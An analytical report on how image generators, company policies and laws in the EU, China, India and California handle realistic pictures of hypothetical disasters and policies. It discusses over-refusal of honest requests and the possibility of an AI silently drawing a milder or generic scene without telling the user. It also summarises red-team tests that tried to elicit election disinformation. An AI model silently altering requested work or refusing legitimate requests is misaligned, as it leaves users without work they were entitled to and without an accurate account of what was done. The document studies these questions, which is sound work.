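Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* state that Gemini should not produce incorrect information that endangers people's physical safety, "such as erroneous disaster alerts or inaccurate news about ongoing violence". This rule is about the output and the harm it could do, so applying it doesn't require guessing the user's motives. It also fits the recorded cases, in which urgency caused most of the harm.

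It is hard to apply to a picture on its own, though. A photorealistic image of a burning port doesn't show when the port burned, and it becomes inaccurate news only when somebody presents it as current. A generator could look for features that make a scene resemble a news bulletin, such as a broadcaster's logo or the word "live". But a filter that blocked every invented alert would also block Tokyo's Mount Fuji film, which includes one. Google says that context matters and that it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses, so it would presumably allow the Tokyo scene.

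Google also prohibits sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional", so calling a scene hypothetical doesn't excuse gore. An image of Gdańsk with collapsed cranes and no casualties would probably be acceptable, but a close view of the dead might not be.

The guidelines cover only Gemini, which Google concedes may sometimes break them. The Google Earth tool that AFP tested was a separate product.

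### Real places

OpenAI comes closest to addressing depictions of hypothetical future events in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5. In both, it warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including "sensitive imagery of real people, places or events", and states that such images violate its usage policies.

The usage policies forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic, but they have no equivalent rule for places or events. Only their general ban on deceit suggests that a picture of Gdańsk could break them. The card for version 2.5 doesn't define "sensitive". A missile strike on a named port probably qualifies and a street without cars probably doesn't, but it's unclear whether a flood does.

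Rules written to protect people can also limit pictures of places. OpenAI's 2025 guidance on images barred users from editing a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, this would stop a planner from adding flood water to a photograph of the Hamburg promenade with recognisable passers-by, even if the planner left the people untouched. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company restricted all video uploads at launch, as well as image uploads that showed a photorealistic person, so the planner could not have started from footage of the promenade. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) carries a notice that Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026.

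### Campaigns, lobbying and national security

The rules are firmer about politics. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging", including visual assets, for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Midjourney forbids making images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election's outcome, and mentions no minimum scale.

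These bans apply to honest pictures as well as false ones. The Republican advertisement about a second Biden term would fall under Midjourney's rule, and very likely under OpenAI's, even if every scene carried a large notice that the event had not happened. The Oxford request is less clear. A residents' group that made one picture of a car-free High Street for a public consultation would not be campaigning in OpenAI's sense, but it might be lobbying if it sent the picture to councillors to win their votes. If the city held a referendum and the group generated leaflets in bulk, the ban would apply.

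The written rules are clearest about pictures of policies, which gave the least reason to fear an emergency. The companies worry instead that these pictures could influence votes, and the experiment with car-free American streets gives that worry some basis.

OpenAI also requires review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security purposes. A defence ministry that wanted the Gdańsk picture for an exercise would presumably have to ask for approval, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. A civilian port authority planning for the same strike can't easily tell from the policies whether it needs approval too.

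The table applies each rule to the three invented requests, assuming the user is honest. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, and the companies might decide differently.

| Rule | Hamburg flood | Gdańsk strike | Oxford without cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no false alerts or news, no gratuitous violence | Allowed unless it looks like an alert | Allowed unless it looks like news or is gory | Allowed |
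| OpenAI: no sensitive deepfakes of real places or events | Unclear | Probably barred | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI: no campaigning or lobbying, approval for national security | Allowed | Approval needed for military use | Depends on the use |
| Midjourney: no campaign images | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if meant to sway an election |

### From banned subjects to judgement

OpenAI used to rely more on lists of banned subjects. Its early rules for the generator DALL-E barred images of "major conspiracies or events related to major ongoing geopolitical events". With Russia at war in Ukraine, that rule would have barred an image of a strike on a Polish port, whatever the user's purpose.

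OpenAI loosened its approach in March 2025, when it released image generation in GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Willison (2025) quotes her description of a shift "from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach" meant to prevent real-world harm. Jang also argued that AI company employees should not be the arbiters of what people may create. For example, OpenAI chose not to ban the swastika outright, because it has educational and cultural uses, and worked on ways to recognise and refuse harmful ones.

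That approach works better for swastikas than for floods. A picture with a swastika often contains clues to its purpose, since a museum display looks different from a recruiting poster. The Hamburg picture can be identical in a planning document and in a hoax, so examining it more closely won't show which use is intended.

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave in general. It matters for images because ChatGPT's language model can use image generation as a tool, and the spec typically leaves the choice of tools to the model. The policy checks and monitors described in the system card are separate, so they can still block a request that the language model accepted.

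OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, gives a reason for the latest revision that fits this subject well. Models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values that now organise the document, and each has some bearing on the Gdańsk request:

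- Faithfulness to human intent includes reading the context of a conversation. An hour of discussion about evacuation routes makes a port authority's purpose more believable than the bare prompt does.
- Harm minimisation covers the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, as well as fixed safety limits. After so many cases, the loss of a caption is foreseeable.
- Honesty and transparency require the model to be truthful about what it has done and what it is uncertain about. A model that quietly drew a generic port in place of Gdańsk would fall short of that.
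- Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act, which favours helping the planner.
- Care extends to the people affected, here including dock workers' families who might see the picture without its explanation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that these values often conflict. According to Mowshowitz, the document gives some guidance for such conflicts: the model should ask for clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants, which is another argument against silent substitution. But Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help a model with difficult cases. A request for a realistic depiction of a strike on a real port, from someone with a plausible reason, is a difficult case.

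The Spec has a more specific default for policy requests. Newsroom America reports that models should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer one from what they think the user wants to hear. A user should therefore not get a picture with café tables just because they sound like a supporter of the Oxford car ban. Staying objective is easier in text, where a model can describe two possibilities, than in a single picture, which has to show the shops either open or shut.

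The Spec's order of authority could also be useful. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in 2026. A city that built a flood-picture service on OpenAI's models could instruct the model to write "simulation: this event has not happened" on every image, and a resident could not override the instruction by asking for a clean copy. The model might not always comply, as OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

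### Testing generators with election pictures

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make election disinformation with popular image generators. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that the group succeeded in 41% of its attempts overall and 65% of those with Midjourney, the worst result of any tool. The pictures included Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed, Donald Trump in a jail cell and a box of ballots in a dumpster.

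The group tested whether a tool would produce a picture that someone could use to mislead voters. That is a reasonable question, but the test cannot separate false claims from hypothetical ones. Trump was facing criminal charges in 2024, so a picture of him in a cell could have been used as fake news or to illustrate an article on what a conviction would mean. The group counted it as disinformation because of how someone might use it.

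Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said a few weeks later that the company would have to "put our foot down on it a bit". GZERO Media then asked Midjourney for an image of Biden and Trump shaking hands and received an error message suggesting that the prompt violated community standards. One attempt is weak evidence about the whole system, but a handshake between two rivals is a fairly harmless political image. GZERO Media thought Midjourney did not want to police which political speech is acceptable. Midjourney's earlier reported ban on the word "arrested" likewise spared the company from judging each picture.

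### OpenAI's own tests

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has more recent figures. OpenAI wrote challenging prompts meant to produce images that break its policies and ran them through the whole system, including the filters. It tested Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind version 2.5, and the older ChatGPT Images 2.0. An automated evaluation sorted the results into three outcomes.

| Model and prompts | Acceptable picture shown | Request blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
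|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0, all prompts | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Flare, all prompts | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Sunburst, all prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sunburst, violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Sunburst, political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

OpenAI wrote the prompts to get prohibited pictures, but the most common outcome was an acceptable picture. The system must often have drawn something milder than the prompt called for. OpenAI doesn't report in the card whether the system told users about the change, which matters a great deal when a user wanted an identifiable place.

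The filters look effective. For Sunburst, about 23% of prompts were either blocked or produced a prohibited picture, and the system blocked 21.9 of those 23 percentage points, or 95%. The filters stopped at most that share of prohibited pictures, because OpenAI refuses some requests before any picture exists, and nobody knows how many of those would have produced acceptable ones.

Some differences between the models come from very few pictures. The percentages for political prompts are consistent with a set of about 280, in which case Sunburst showed one prohibited picture, Flare two and the older model three. OpenAI says none of the differences in prohibited pictures was statistically significant. But both new models showed significantly more acceptable pictures and blocked significantly fewer requests than Images 2.0, which fits the company's move away from broad refusals.

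The categories include sexual content, hate, extremism, self-harm, violence and politics, but not disasters, real places or hypothetical events, so there is no separate test for the deepfakes of real places that the card warns about. The "political" and "violence" prompts may include a few such scenes, but OpenAI doesn't break them down. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for a newer model, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

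### What nobody has measured

OpenAI's test contains no harmless prompts, so it cannot measure over-refusal. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a picture of the Gdańsk strike in the same words and 50 of them are planning a hoax (both numbers are invented). A filter that reads only the prompt has to treat all of them alike. If it blocks everyone, it stops 50 hoaxes and refuses 9,950 people who had some other purpose, yet it would get a perfect score of 0% for the share of prohibited pictures shown.

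The election tests have the same limitation, apart from GZERO Media's single handshake. AFP's requests to the Google Earth tool come closest to a test on this subject, but AFP was looking for pictures the tool should not have made.

None of these tests covers requests in which the user makes clear that the event is hypothetical. It is therefore unknown how often current generators would refuse requests from Hamburg's flood planners, or whether they treat requests to depict a flood in 2050 differently from requests to depict one today.

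Researchers could measure over-refusal with a simple test. They could collect real requests from planners, teachers and campaigners, add requests for fake breaking news about the same places, and submit both sets to several generators. They would repeat each request, because a generator can respond differently to the same words, and record for each attempt whether the system fulfilled the request, labelled the picture, changed the scene, asked a question or refused, and whether it told the user about any change. The refusal rate for the honest requests would be the first direct measure of over-refusal for pictures of this kind.

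## Legal duties to label imagined events

Companies can change their own rules at any time, as OpenAI has done, but several governments now impose duties that companies cannot drop, most of which concern disclosure. The European Union's AI Act allows a generator to produce an image of a flooded Venice or a burning port, but regulates how the company and the publisher must identify the image.

### The EU's two duties and their dates

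Article 50 of the act sets transparency duties, two of which are relevant to pictures. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

The first duty falls on the provider, the company that puts a generator on the market under its own name. The provider must mark every output, whatever it depicts, in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as AI-made, as far as this is technically feasible. Standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the original are exempt, but adding a metre of water to a photograph of the Hamburg promenade would hardly qualify.

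The second duty falls on the deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system for more than personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer who makes a "deep fake" must disclose that AI generated or altered it. People must be able to see or hear this notice without a special tool, so the provider's invisible watermark does not meet this requirement.

Both duties began on August 2, 2026. A few weeks earlier, the European Union had amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm summary *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case, 2026). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the resulting timetable. Generators on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to start marking their output, so that grace period has just ended. Deployers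 got no extra time. Nobody has to label pictures made before August 2, though the Commission encourages it.

The amendment also bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and lists refusal training and output filters among the safeguards a company could use. The ban does not cover fake disasters or attacks. A company that refuses the Gdańsk request is therefore following its own policy, and one that fulfils it does not breach Article 50 as long as it marks the file.

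### Venice in 2100

Suppose an environmental group uses an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of St Mark's Square in 2100, with water halfway up the arcades, and posts it on a public Instagram account. Whether the group must label the picture depends on whether the picture is a deep fake.

The act defines a deep fake as a picture, sound or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide this into four tests, all of which a picture must pass to count as a deep fake: resemblance, an existing subject, a subject of a listed kind, and false appearance.

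The square settles the first three because it is a real place that anyone would recognise. The definition lists places and events as alternatives, so the group cannot rely on the fact that the flood of 2100 does not exist. The flood would probably qualify as well, because the Commission reads "existing" to include anything that can plausibly exist or could have existed, and excludes only the unrealistic, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. In November 2019 the water in Venice reached 187 centimetres above the local reference level, so a flooded St Mark's Square is clearly plausible.

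This is a very broad reading of the word "existing". A stricter court could hold that a place or event has to exist now or have existed in the past. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. But even the stricter reading would cover the Venice picture, because the square exists, and would exempt only scenes in invented places.

That leaves the question of false appearance, and here the two sides have real arguments.

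The picture is arguably a deep fake because it looks like a photograph and people know Venice floods, so someone scrolling past could easily take it for this morning's high tide. It doesn't matter that the group didn't intend to fool anyone, because the Commission says the test is objective. The group also has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the picture, including children and people who know little about AI. A false impression among those viewers may be enough, even if a typical adult would understand that the scene is imagined.

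The first argument against is that nobody can think a camera took a picture with "2100" in large figures across it. The Commission accepts that a picture may fall outside the definition of a deep fake when its audience doesn't expect it to be authentic, and adds that photorealism alone does not decide the question. In a similar example, which the Commission does not regard as a deep fake, a television presenter walks through mountains and talks about the retreat of the glaciers, while an AI-altered background shows how far the ice has shrunk. The comparison has limits, since the glaciers did retreat and a presenter is there to explain, while the Venice picture shows something that may never happen and circulates without an explanation.

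The word "truthful" is also hard to apply to pictures of the future. The Commission separates authenticity, which concerns how the content came about, from truthfulness, which concerns whether it is factually correct. A viewer who knows that a picture of flooding in 2100 is a projection can still be misled if it shows water twice as deep as any climate model supports. But nobody can yet check the picture against the facts. For now, one can say at most that it misrepresents the forecast, and it is unclear whether that makes it a deep fake.

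The undated picture on a public account probably counts as a deep fake, and the dated one in a planning document probably does not. If so, the law has the odd consequence that an effective status label can remove the duty to add an origin label, even though no one has to provide a status label.

### Would the fiction exception help?

Article 50 has a lighter rule for deep fakes that form part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The maker must still disclose the use of AI, but may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A line in a film's credits or a notice on a gallery wall would presumably qualify.

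A lawyer for the group could argue that the picture is fiction because the flood of 2100 is imaginary. The Commission describes fictional works as cultural works in an imaginary but lifelike setting. An artist who exhibited twelve pictures of a drowned Venice would have a good claim that they are fiction.

An environmental group that publishes a deep fake to persuade people that a danger is real would not qualify for the exception for creative works. The European Commission says that where a deep fake is both informative and creative, "the informative character should always prevail". It also wants the exception read strictly, excluding anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. Most honest pictures of hypothetical future events have the same problem. A flood engineer, a civil defence office and a campaigner against a car ban all want viewers to take the scene seriously, and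 their claim to the exception weakens the more seriously they mean it.

The table applies the rules to the same picture in different hands. The entries are interpretations, and a national authority might disagree.

| Who publishes the Venice picture | Deep fake? | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| A resident, for fun, on a private account | Probably | Nothing under Article 50 |
| The environmental group, with no date in the frame | Yes | Add a visible notice that AI made it |
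| The city, in a consultation paper headed "2100" | Probably not | Nothing, though a notice would be prudent |
| An artist, in an exhibition | Probably | Disclose it discreetly |
| A newspaper that republishes the group's picture | Yes | Nothing under Article 50, perhaps something under media rules |

### People outside the duty

The Commission's final guidelines exempt people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media from the labeling duty. An earlier draft denied the exemption to anyone who made a deep fake public. An account that regularly earns money from its clips would count as professional, but a private individual posting a prank would not.

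People and platforms that only pass a picture on are not deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The maker does not have to anticipate how the picture is used beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. If the city puts the Venice picture in a newsletter for subscribers and someone copies it to X as news, the city has done nothing wrong, and the person who copied it has no duty under Article 50.

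The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and the measures it lists include prominent markings on deceptive images. This provision applies whatever tool made the image. The film of Paris under bombardment, made with ordinary computer graphics, would fall under it but not under the AI Act.

The Belgian and Georgian broadcasts made famous the problem of viewers who join late and miss an opening notice. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the maker of a video can foresee that people will join late, the maker must repeat the notice where possible. The Commission also rejects information that viewers can easily miss, such as a notice under layers of menus, so the labels that some platforms put in a post's description may not be enough for deployers to comply.

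### The code of practice

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted a voluntary code of practice to go with the act. One section covers marking by providers and the other labelling by deployers, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies, without adding any duties. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have kept to the code. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories as of November 18, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models.

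Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* describes the code's three free icons, "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" and a plain "AI". The suggested place is the top right corner of the picture, and on video the icon has to reappear after advertisements. All three icons label the content's origin. The picture of the Hamburg promenade with painted-in water would carry "AI MODIFIED", which is accurate, but viewers couldn't tell from it whether AI added the flood or brightened the sky.

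### How the EU enforces it

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office handles generators whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and anyone may file a complaint. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies, so a design studio with a turnover of €400,000 risks a fine of at most €12,000 for an unlabelled image of Venice.

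The Court of Justice has not had time to rule on any of these questions in four months. Until it does, a cautious publisher will label everything, but in the experiments on labels, "AI-generated" made some people doubt true claims too.

### China

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, impose labelling duties on more people than EU law does. Companies that run generators must put a visible label on output that could confuse the public and a hidden record in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for that record and tell viewers that a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being so, depending on the evidence. Users who post AI content must declare it, and the Measures, unlike EU law, have no exemption for private individuals. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

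A user, such as an architect, can ask for a copy without the visible label. The company may provide one after explaining the user's own labelling duty, but it must keep a record of the request, including who made it, for at least six months.

The measures do not distinguish hypothetical scenes from others, so the Venice picture would need a label in China whatever its date. The label is again about origin, and it does not protect a person who posts a false report. China's criminal law punishes anyone who invents a report of a disaster or other emergency and spreads it online, or who knowingly spreads a false one, if this seriously disrupts public order. The sentence is up to three years, or three to seven if the consequences are serious. In lesser cases, police can impose short detention without a trial.

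Chinese police have used laws against spreading false information to detain people over AI-generated images. They detained the publisher of an invented bridge collapse in Chongqing even though it carried an AI label. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, police in Qinghai detained a person who had linked an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble to the disaster. A picture with a caption such as "scenario for 2050" should fall outside these laws, because it reports nothing false. Local police might not respect that distinction, particularly if the scenario embarrassed officials.

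### India

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The changes, which took effect on February 20, cover realistic synthetic audio and visual material that people are likely to take for a real person or event. Services that let users make such material must label it prominently and embed a lasting record of its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection for what users post.

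India's rules are unusual in mentioning hypothetical content. They exclude documents, training materials and research prepared in good faith with illustrative or hypothetical content, provided the result is not a false document or record. A port authority that put the Gdańsk picture in a training manual could rely on this exclusion. The environmental group probably could not rely on it for its Venice post, because an Instagram post meant to be widely shared is not much like a manual.

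India's rules also require a service to take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain material at all, including deceptive pictures that misrepresent an event as having happened. That description fits a hoax but not a labelled scenario. However, the software receives the prompt before anyone has presented the picture as real or hypothetical. A cautious company might block both, and India's exclusion for hypothetical material would then have little practical effect.

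### California

California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. The legislature first set it to begin on January 1, 2026, then postponed it to August 2, 2026, the date on which the EU's Article 50 began to apply. Three duties fall on the company:

- put a hidden record in each image, video or audio file, with the company's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier
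- offer the user the option of a visible notice that AI made the content
- provide a free tool with which the public can check whether the company's system made a file

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms to begin showing users the available provenance data in 2027.

The law covers depictions of hypothetical events because it covers all AI-generated images. Users choose whether to include the visible notice, so the law doesn't burden architects who honestly present planned buildings, but it doesn't stop hoaxers either. The hidden record will include the date the image was made, which would help a fact-checker show that a picture of a "flood this morning" is two years old.

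| Law | Who must act | Visible label | Hypothetical scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generator companies and professional users | Required on deep fakes | Covered if plausible and likely to mislead |
| China's labelling measures | Generator companies, platforms and all users who post | Required where content could confuse | Covered like any other |
| India's 2026 rules | Generator services, platforms and their users | Required on realistic content | Covered, except good-faith illustrative material |
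| California's act | Large generator companies, platforms from 2027 | Optional for the user | Covered like any other |

None of the four requires anyone to state that the event has not happened.

### Older laws on hoaxes

Laws against false alarms come closer to that question because they depend on whether a person lied about an emergency. They apply to whoever spreads the story, regardless of how the picture was made.

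Under Italy's penal code, anyone who raises an alarm with the authorities by announcing a disaster that does not exist faces up to six months' detention or a fine. If someone copied the Venice picture, posted it as tonight's flood and set off a rescue operation, a prosecutor would look at this offence first. The group that created the picture made no such announcement.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to send a message one knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. This offence is narrow. The maker of the fake picture of a damaged bridge in Lancaster, which delayed 32 trains, knew it was false, but if the aim was a joke or attention, a prosecutor would have trouble proving an intention to harm anyone.

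American federal law makes it a crime to convey false information about bombings and certain other serious crimes in circumstances where people may reasonably believe it. This includes false claims that such a crime will take place, so a picture of a bombed port captioned "this happens on Friday" could be an illegal hoax. The same picture captioned "What if this happened?" would not be, and neither would a picture of a flood, because a flood is not a crime.

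The 1992 US rule on broadcast hoaxes comes closest in American law to rewarding status labels. A radio or television station breaks the rule if it broadcasts a report of a crime or catastrophe that it knows to be false, and substantial public harm is foreseeable and does follow. The regulator presumes that harm was not foreseeable if a disclaimer clearly describes the programme as fiction and the station presents it in a reasonable way. Imedi's single spoken notice before its report of an invented invasion of Georgia would have been a good test of what counts as reasonable. The rule covers only broadcasters, so neither the duty nor the presumption applies to a generative model or a TikTok account.

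All these offences require someone to lie, but images often lose their context without anyone lying. These laws also wouldn't normally apply to the company that provides the generator, because it doesn't know what its users will claim.

### Free speech

Objections to labelling laws have gone furthest in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to exclude false statements as a category from constitutional protection. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, distinguished laws against false reports of crimes and catastrophes because they typically apply only where serious harm is likely. After that case, a ban on realistic pictures of imaginary floods would be very hard to defend if it covered pictures that deceive and harm no one.

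Compulsory labels are easier to defend, but not if they have to be too large. A 2024 California law against deceptive election content allowed parody only if it carried a label in text as large as the largest text on the screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign advertisement with a synthetic Kamala Harris voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, partly because a label of that size would have filled the screen and obscured the joke. In August 2025 he held that the law violated the First Amendment.

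The decision concerned political satire, which courts protect more strongly than most speech, and a small line reading "simulation" is a much lighter burden. Still, the decision is in tension with the evidence on which notices work. A notice has to be large enough to remain visible in a cropped, compressed copy, but the larger the notice a government requires, the more it looks like interference with the picture. California's AI Transparency Act mostly avoids this problem by letting users choose whether to include a visible notice.

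The legal position also depends on who decides what counts as false. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an Indian rule that would have let a government unit identify false online content about the government's own business. Such a unit could say without controversy that a depicted flood has not happened. But if it labelled a picture of the Oxford High Street without cars, or of a city after a disputed migration policy, as unrealistic, it would be taking a side.

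## Weighing the options, with worked requests

The labelling laws mostly leave companies free to decide whether their generators will draw the port of Gdańsk after a missile strike, and the companies' own rules barely address the question. Both sides have good arguments, though some are weaker than they first appear.

### The case for making the picture

A council has to vote on a flood wall before the flood happens, when there are no photographs of it. According to the Landscape Institute's *Visual Representation of Development Proposals* (2019), British guidance for landscape professionals, people who judge a proposed development normally receive images of how it might look, and similar images can illustrate the effects of climate change.

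In *The politics of past and future*, the philosopher Megan Hyska also gives a political reason. People have always talked about the future, but only those with artistic skill could show others a vivid version of it. Generators let everyone else do this too. Hyska describes a 2022 experiment in which participants wrote down what a re-imagined world would contain, such as vertical gardens along neighbourhood roads, and a text-to-image model drew it. She thinks images can sometimes give people an understanding that words don't.

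Free expression is also at stake. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an announcement that later versions have superseded, that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". A novelist may describe a ruined Gdańsk and a painter may paint one, so a ban on generating an image of one needs a reason that doesn't apply to novels or paintings.

Finally, the availability of other generators reduces both the benefit and the harm of a refusal, because a hoaxer can get the same picture elsewhere and a planner who opens another app loses only a few minutes. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on who switches. Suppose that it sends eight in ten hoaxers to another generator but only three in ten honest users (both figures are invented). The refusal then prevents a fifth of the hoaxes and leaves seven in ten honest users without a picture. It also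 prevents any accidents those users' pictures would have caused, but a label inside the frame would prevent many of the same accidents and still let them have their pictures. Some of the honest users who do switch will end up with an open-weight model that adds no marks.

### The case for holding back

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) notes that people learn most things from what others tell them. They can usually trust what they hear, partly because speakers know that a recording might expose a lie. In 1974 a White House tape ended months of denials by President Nixon, who could be heard ordering the CIA to interfere in the Watergate investigation. More often, recordings deter lies without being played, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop", a last check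 on what people claim to know.

Rini gives the example of an 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily. It looked wrong to Rini, who had been there, and a photograph confirmed that the painter had rearranged the view. We can trust a painting only as much as we trust its painter. Rini fears that once convincing fakes are common, people will treat recordings the same way, and that this general distrust will do more damage than belief in any particular fake.

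With floods, the fear is that a council could insist its new barrier held and dismiss a resident's clip of water pouring over it, because anyone can generate such a clip.

Rini anticipates the objection that people kept trusting photographs after Photoshop. One reply is that video grips people more than still pictures do, and another is that a doubter could once ask for a second recording, which a generator can now supply too. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes Rini's predictions and argues that the technology is not especially good at producing believable political misinformation. Hyska points out that photographers have been able to fake pictures since the 19th century, and that professional norms against doing so helped to keep the public's trust. The evidence since then is mixed. Reviewers in the crisis-video experiment described earlier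 mistook some real clips for generated ones, which fits Rini's worry, but nobody ran the same test in 2010, so we can't tell whether such mistakes have become more common.

Rini's argument counts against some pictures of the future much more than others. The crisis Rini describes begins when people dispute whether a recording is real. Nobody will dispute that about a picture with "2100" written across it, but a copy without the date can start such a dispute. So the argument supports keeping imagined scenes recognisable as imagined, and refusing to generate them only where that is impossible.

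### What an openly imagined picture claims

Hyska's account of communication, which builds on the philosopher Paul Grice, shows why an openly fictional picture can mislead even if it asserts nothing. Grice distinguished telling from showing. When someone tells you something, you believe it partly because you can see that they want you to, but when they show you something, you can rely on evidence that doesn't depend on them. In Grice's example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, and Salome needn't trust Herod to conclude that John is dead.

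A photograph can show that a promenade flooded, but a generated picture of the promenade in 2050 can't show what will happen, because nobody has evidence from 2050. People can still use such a picture to make a claim. An artist who exhibits a picture of a flooded Hamburg may be claiming nothing about the city's future. A flood engineer who puts the same picture in a planning document is claiming that, under stated conditions, the water would reach the door handle in the picture, and the engineer can be wrong by half a metre.

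Hyska discusses a clip that the American commentator Jack Posobiec broadcast in March 2023. In it, President Biden appeared to announce military conscription, and then Posobiec called the scene an AI "pre-creation" of what could happen. Viewers who watched to the end had no reason to think Biden had given the speech. But Posobiec was still claiming that Biden might well do it, and he used a vivid scene instead of evidence to make that claim.

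A notice that the event has not happened therefore corrects one false belief but does not address whether the prediction is accurate. Planners have long faced a similar problem. According to the *Guidelines for landscape and visual impact assessment* (2013), photomontages for planning applications must be technically accurate, while pictures that merely convey the nature of a development may not need the same accuracy. Because the two can look alike, everyone involved needs to know which kind they are looking at.

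### Who deceives when a copy circulates

Rini notes that anyone who passes on information implies that they are sincere and that they know what they are talking about. Someone who crops out a label and writes "happening now" is insincere, but many people who share a picture sincerely don't know whether it is real. Anika K (2026) found in *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared To Show Volcanic Eruption in Indonesia* that the news organisation NDTV Profit had shared the synthetic eruption video. Presumably its staff believed the video and hadn't checked it.

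The maker may have done nothing wrong. In October 2026 Lead Stories investigated a clip of a ship vanishing under an enormous wave, which people were sharing as real. Copies labelled as AI-generated had been online since at least March, and the original creator remains unknown.

An honest maker can still be careless, though. In *Design Fiction*, Coulton, Lindley and Akmal (2016) discuss invented prototypes and documents that designers use to explore possible futures. Two of the three had written a conference paper about a fictional trial in which retired police officers and soldiers flew drones to catch illegal parking and dog fouling. They listed "design fiction" among the keywords and admitted the invention in the conclusion, but the reviewers' comments suggested that they had not fully understood that the trial was made up. Coulton and colleagues also recall Orson Welles's 1938 radio play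 about a Martian invasion, which included four announcements that it was fiction. Some listeners believed it anyway, though people now dispute how many.

In their view, familiarity with the form is a key reason audiences mistake fiction for fact. A maker who chooses the form of a news bulletin or a phone clip makes this mistake more likely, as does the company whose generator supplies it. Both can foresee this, though neither is lying.

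Honest makers also have a motive to drop the notice. In 2002, two designers exhibited an imaginary telephone implant for teeth. One reporter lost interest on learning it was only an idea, so they told the next they hoped to build a prototype. Time magazine named the implant one of the year's best inventions. This is a good reason for a generator to add the notice by default, before the user is tempted to leave it out.

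### A simple comparison

The arguments can be put into one inequality. Let B be the expected benefit of a picture to the user and its honest audience, p the chance that somebody presents it or a copy of it as real, and H the harm if that happens. A generator should fulfil the request when

B > p × H.

p has to be smaller than B ÷ H. If a false report of a strike on Gdańsk does a thousand times as much harm as one picture does good, a company can accept a risk below one in a thousand.

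A generator can also label or alter the picture, so the company should calculate B − p × H for each response and choose the one with the highest result. The table does this for Gdańsk, using invented figures. B and H are measured in person-hours, and H is 10,000, as if 5,000 people each spent two hours finding out whether their relatives were safe. In the last column, a border crisis has made misuse ten times as likely.

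| Response | Benefit | Chance of misuse | Net benefit, quiet week | Net benefit, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
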